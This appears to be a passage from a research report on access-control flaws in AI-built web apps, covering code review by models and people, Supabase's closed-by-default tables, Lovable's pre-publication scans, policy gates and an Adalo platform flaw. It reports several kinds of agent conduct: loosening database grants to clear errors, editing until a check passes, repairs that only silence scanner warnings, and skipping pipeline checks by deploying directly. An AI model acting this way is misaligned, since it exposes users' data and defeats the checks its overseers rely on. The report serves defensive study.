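A model seems to review its own work little better in a fresh session. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the pieces scored an F1 of 27.1% when it reviewed them in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported a benefit from fresh sessions, but the later analysis dropped one run because its records might not have been genuine model output.

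A second review may be more useful if a different model does it. One review by the same model and one by another found 56.7% of Song's planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Most of the errors were unrelated to security.

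The instructions matter more. In Duarte and colleagues' test, the same model found six times as many flaws when only the procedure changed. Sun and colleagues' agents also found most of the flaws in their own code when asked directly whether it had bugs. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, repeated self-critique helped DeepSeek on the tasks chosen for common, recognisable flaws but not on the other two benchmarks. An instruction to list every endpoint and state who may use it is therefore more promising than a request to "review the changes".

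Forcing the agent to respond to alerts has had mixed results. Lunghi and colleagues' system deleted the flagged code, so the model could not ignore an alert. Deleting the code helped when the alert was right and the model was capable, but broke working programs when the alert was wrong. None of these experiments tested the block that Deng and colleagues propose for risks an agent has noticed but not fixed.

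A decision to block code should probably depend on running a test, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a report of a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. For the invoice endpoint, the equivalent test is to sign in as one customer and request another's invoice.

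### Human reviewers

Researchers have rarely measured how often people catch missing access rules in ordinary code review. Only two of the 14 engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed found a security problem that the task had not mentioned. The benchmark of Firefox, OpenSSL and similar projects includes only flaws that got past whatever review the projects gave them, 265 in all, so it cannot show how many others reviewers caught.

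Experts also disagree about what counts as secure. Two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled 50 AI-written programs for Lunghi and colleagues, and agreed on only 33. One engineer labelled 30 programs secure, while the other labelled only 17 secure.

People can also get access rules wrong when repairing a known flaw. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) examined the official patch for OpenEMR, a medical records system in which patients could reach each other's appointments. The patch looked for the appointment in a list of the patient's own appointments, but treated the first position, numbered 0, as "not found". As a result, it blocked other patients but could also lock patients out of their own appointments.

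No study measures how detection rates change as agents produce more code, but a hypothetical example shows how review could fall behind. Suppose a reviewer can read 40 changes a month, one change in ten has a flaw, and she catches half of the flaws in what she reads. If the team makes 40 changes, two flaws get through. If agents raise the total to 120 and she still reads 40, she catches two of 12 flaws and ten get through. Five times as many flaws are released from three times as much code, even though the flaw rate and her catch rate on the changes she reads are the same.

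According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the software project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could not keep up with the volume. An AI reviewer that sends one engineer 77 reports per application could similarly overload her.

A reviewer could prioritize changes that mention permissions or policies, but that would miss the most common error. A change that adds an invoice endpoint without an ownership check may not mention permissions.

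## Safer platform defaults and checks before publication

Reviewers can easily overlook a missing access rule. With a closed default, that omission exposes nothing, because the data stays private until someone grants access. If the sports club's database had blocked public access from the start, the assistant could have left out the access rules without making anyone's address public. The treasurer would have seen a broken page and complained, and neither he nor the assistant would have needed to know anything about security.

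### Supabase closes new tables

On 28 April, Supabase announced in *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (2026) that new tables would no longer be reachable through the Data API unless someone granted access. The change covers the `public` schema, where applications normally keep their tables.

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 28 April | New projects can choose the closed setting |
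| 30 May | The closed setting starts to become the default for new projects, over a few weeks |
| 30 October | The closed setting applies to new tables in existing projects |

Supabase published this schedule in advance. Abbi Labs, which sells scans of AI-built applications, says the October change has taken effect. But in early November, Supabase's guide still described the old grants on existing projects, so either the guide was out of date or the rollout was incomplete.

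Before the change, tables made in Supabase's dashboard had row-level security from the start, but tables made with SQL, the usual route for coding agents, were open unless someone enabled row-level security. Supabase (2026) describes an event trigger, code that the database runs whenever someone creates a table, that enables it automatically. The company added a one-click set-up for the trigger in 2025, but owners still had to know about the option and turn it on.

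The new rule on grants applies however a table is created, including by an AI tool. It doesn't change row-level security, so an assistant still has to get both layers right:

| Grants on `profiles` | Row-level security | Signed-out stranger gets | Signed-in member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (old default) | Off | Every row | Every row |
| Nobody (new default) | Off | An error | An error |
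| Signed-in users | Off | An error | Every row |
| Signed-in users | On, with the "own row only" policy | An error | Their own row |

The third row shows the remaining danger. An assistant that grants access to any signed-in user, with no further check, recreates the invoice shop's flaw. If anyone can register on the site, a stranger can read every address by creating an account.

The new default also covers views, which can bypass row-level security. A commit of 10 June, recorded by the code-testing service Coveralls (2026), made the same change in Supabase's tools for local development and lists views and functions as well as tables. If the local and online defaults differ, an application can work on a developer's machine but fail online, and the developer may rush a fix.

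Existing tables keep their grants so that running applications don't break. The open databases UpGuard found in September will therefore stay open unless their owners act, just as Amazon's change of default did not affect existing buckets. Adding a policy to an old table does not remove its grants, so Supabase advises owners to revoke them separately.

Supabase also now automatically revokes its newer type of secret key when it detects one in a public GitHub repository, according to the company's review. This protects owners who wouldn't have noticed the leak, but it doesn't cover keys for other services.

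### When an agent reopens a closed table

A closed default produces errors, and an agent may open the system to clear them. When a grant is missing, the database returns an error with a command that would add it. Supabase presents this as a way for agents to correct their own mistakes. For the club's table, the suggested command could be:

```sql
grant select on public.profiles to anon;
```

The role `anon` covers every signed-out visitor. Suppose the club's page requests `profiles` before the treasurer's login has finished. The request runs as `anon` and fails, and the database's error message suggests granting access to that role. If the agent runs that command while row-level security is off, the page works, but every address is public again. The right fix is to make the page wait for the login, grant access only to signed-in users and add the policy, but one failed request doesn't contain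 enough information for the database to suggest this.

Supabase gave no figures on how often agents do this. The nearest evidence is the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which agents that had once loosened a control to clear an error did so again in about half of the baseline runs. The rate for ordinary access errors is probably lower, but in the full audit, the researchers rated 77 of the 100 flaws of this kind as high or critical in severity.

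Even when an agent reopens a table, the closed default makes the exposure easier to detect. The agent has to write a grant to `anon`, which a scanner or reviewer can search for, whereas a forgotten rule leaves no text for a scanner to match. Supabase makes a similar argument for explicit grants. It also offers a skill that teaches agents to write the grant along with the row-level rules, but reports no test of whether this prevents unsafe grants.

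### Lovable's scan before publication

A platform can also check an application just before it goes live. Matt Palmer criticized Lovable's first such scan, in 2025, for not checking whether a policy was right.

Lovable (2026) introduced a faster scan on 1 June. The company's current documentation describes two sets of checks:

| | Automatic checks | Advanced checks |
|---|---|---|
| When they run | Before publication, if something relevant has changed | Mostly when someone starts them; Enterprise customers can schedule them |
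| Time | About 10–15 seconds | Usually 3–13 minutes |
| What they examine | Database rules and settings, packages with known flaws, and tools offered to AI assistants without a login | All of the application's code, including who may do what |

Lovable says the automatic checks flag tables without row-level security and rules that give everyone access. They should catch the club's open table and a policy of `true` that admits signed-out visitors. They don't read the application's code, so they would miss an endpoint like the invoice shop's that never checks who owns a record. The advanced checks look for that kind of mistake, but the treasurer would have to know to run them.

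A Lovable user can publish despite a critical finding. In a project that uses Lovable's built-in backend, a window lists the findings and lets the user have Lovable try to fix them or publish anyway. In other projects, the publishing window shows the result on one line. Administrators can block publication until someone resolves the critical findings, and this block is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces. The strictest default therefore applies to companies that are likely to have security staff, while a beginner working alone can ignore the warning and publish.

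Blocking every flagged application would also stop sites whose open tables are meant to be public, such as the club's `fixtures`. Lovable's *Security view* lets users dismiss a finding as intended, but a treasurer who doesn't understand the warning about `profiles` can also dismiss it.

The severity labels also depend on who can open the application. In the advanced scan, some findings that would be critical on a public site appear as warnings if only the owner's workspace has access. If the owner later makes the application public, the labels don't change until someone runs that scan again, so the existing warnings could understate the risk.

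When optional automatic repair is on, Lovable tries to fix up to three findings from the automatic checks each time the user asks it to build something. It makes only changes that are not expected to break the application, which probably leaves the hardest cases to the user, such as a page that works only because its database table is open.

At the launch, Lovable reported that a feature for remembering users' decisions had reduced ignored findings by about 20% in its own tests and made scanning more accurate, but it gave no figure for accuracy. The 20% measures how users respond to warnings, and it could improve even if just as much data is exposed. Crissy Field's sample of Lovable projects spans the launch, but Cornelißen's totals do not separate projects published before June from later ones.

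For a separate fee, customers can have AI agents from the security company Aikido attack the running application. This test does not run by default. Each problem it reports is backed by a successful attack, which is stronger evidence than a suspicious pattern in the code.

### Rules that block a cloud deployment

Companies that use infrastructure as code can put a similar gate in front of their cloud systems. Terraform lists its planned changes before it makes them, and a policy program can read that list and stop the deployment. This simplified example, written in Rego, rejects the open database port from the earlier firewall rule:

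```rego
deny contains "database port open to the internet" if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule"
  r.change.after.cidr_ipv4 == "0.0.0.0/0"
  r.change.after.from_port <= 5432
  r.change.after.to_port >= 5432
}
```

The rule checks each planned change for firewall rules of this type that open a port range including 5432 to every address. Like a closed default, it works even if neither the assistant nor the engineer accounts for the problem, but someone has to write the rule first, which a closed default doesn't require.

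The check also catches only what its writer anticipated. A firewall rule that opens all ports has no port numbers in the file, so the check would miss it. It would also miss two rules that each admit half of all internet addresses. An agent that keeps editing until its plan passes the check could find such a gap without intending to. Some AI repairs in the TerraProbe tests similarly stopped Checkov's warnings but left access unchanged.

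If a check runs only in the company's deployment pipeline, an agent with cloud credentials can skip it by running the deployment commands itself. The large cloud providers let an organisation set rules that the provider enforces on every request, whichever tool sends it. An agent can bypass those rules only if it has permission to change them, so it should not have that permission.

The scanner studies described earlier suggest which flaws a pre-publication check could detect, but they did not measure how many unsafe deployments such a check prevents.

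### A platform flaw that no customer could fix

Checks on individual applications are little help when the platform ignores access rules. CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes this flaw in Adalo, a service for building applications without code. When an application displayed a list of users, Adalo's database sent their complete records to the browser, even if the builder had chosen to show only some fields. A leaderboard that displayed only names and scores could therefore expose email addresses.

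The database also did not check which application a request came from. A user of one Adalo application could query the tables of another and retrieve full records. The token needed for these requests was visible in the browser, stayed valid for about 20 days and worked from any website. CERT put the number of affected applications at more than a million. There was also evidence that deleted records might remain accessible.

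If the club's treasurer had used Adalo, no setting would have protected his members' phone numbers. Even if he had hidden the numbers from every page and required a login, a user of an unrelated application could still have fetched them. In the dispute over CVE-2025-48757, Lovable could argue that its customers were able to add the missing rules, but Adalo's customers had no way to do so.

CERT notified Adalo on 3 April 2026. When CERT published its note on 8 July, Adalo had acknowledged the problem but had no patch, and CERT advised customers to assume that their data might be exposed and to avoid storing sensitive information on the platform. In the note, CERT does not report any data theft or attribute the flaw to AI-written code. The case therefore shows how much customers depend on a platform, but it is not evidence about AI coding assistants.

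### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, including some software makers, to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" from 11 December 2027. It allows an exception for products tailored to a business customer who agrees to a different configuration.

The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, along with any online service that a product needs to work and that its manufacturer is responsible for. An app builder that people use only through a website probably falls outside it, as does the club's own site. A builder that also sells a desktop or phone app that relies on its servers is more likely to be covered. The Act therefore can't be relied on to make every app builder's defaults secure.

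### How to measure the effect of a new default

Repeated scans could show whether Supabase's change works. Researchers could compare projects created shortly before 30 May 2026 with projects created after the rollout, testing each at the same age because older projects have had more time to add tables or fix mistakes. They would request the same table names with each site's public key and record whether the database returned rows, an empty result or a permission error. A permission error usually means that a grant is missing, while an empty result could come from a policy or an empty table.

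A study of the new default would not need large samples. UpGuard found readable personal data on about 3% of the sites it checked. If the new default halved that share, a study with about 1,500 projects in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. UpGuard's scan covered far more sites, about 300,000.

Timing is a bigger problem because Lovable launched its new scan on 1 June, two days after Supabase began changing the default, so a simple comparison of Lovable projects could not separate the two effects. Models also improved during the year. Supabase planned to email the owners of all active projects about the change, and some owners may have closed old tables as a result, which would make the default look less effective than it was.

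The October stage allows a better comparison because old and new tables can sit in the same project. Researchers could use monthly scans to compare tables that first appeared after 30 October with older tables in the same databases. Both would share an owner, and often an assistant, but only the new tables would have been closed by default. If the new tables were open much less often, the default would be the most likely reason. A person or an agent would have had to open any new table that still returned personal data to a stranger.
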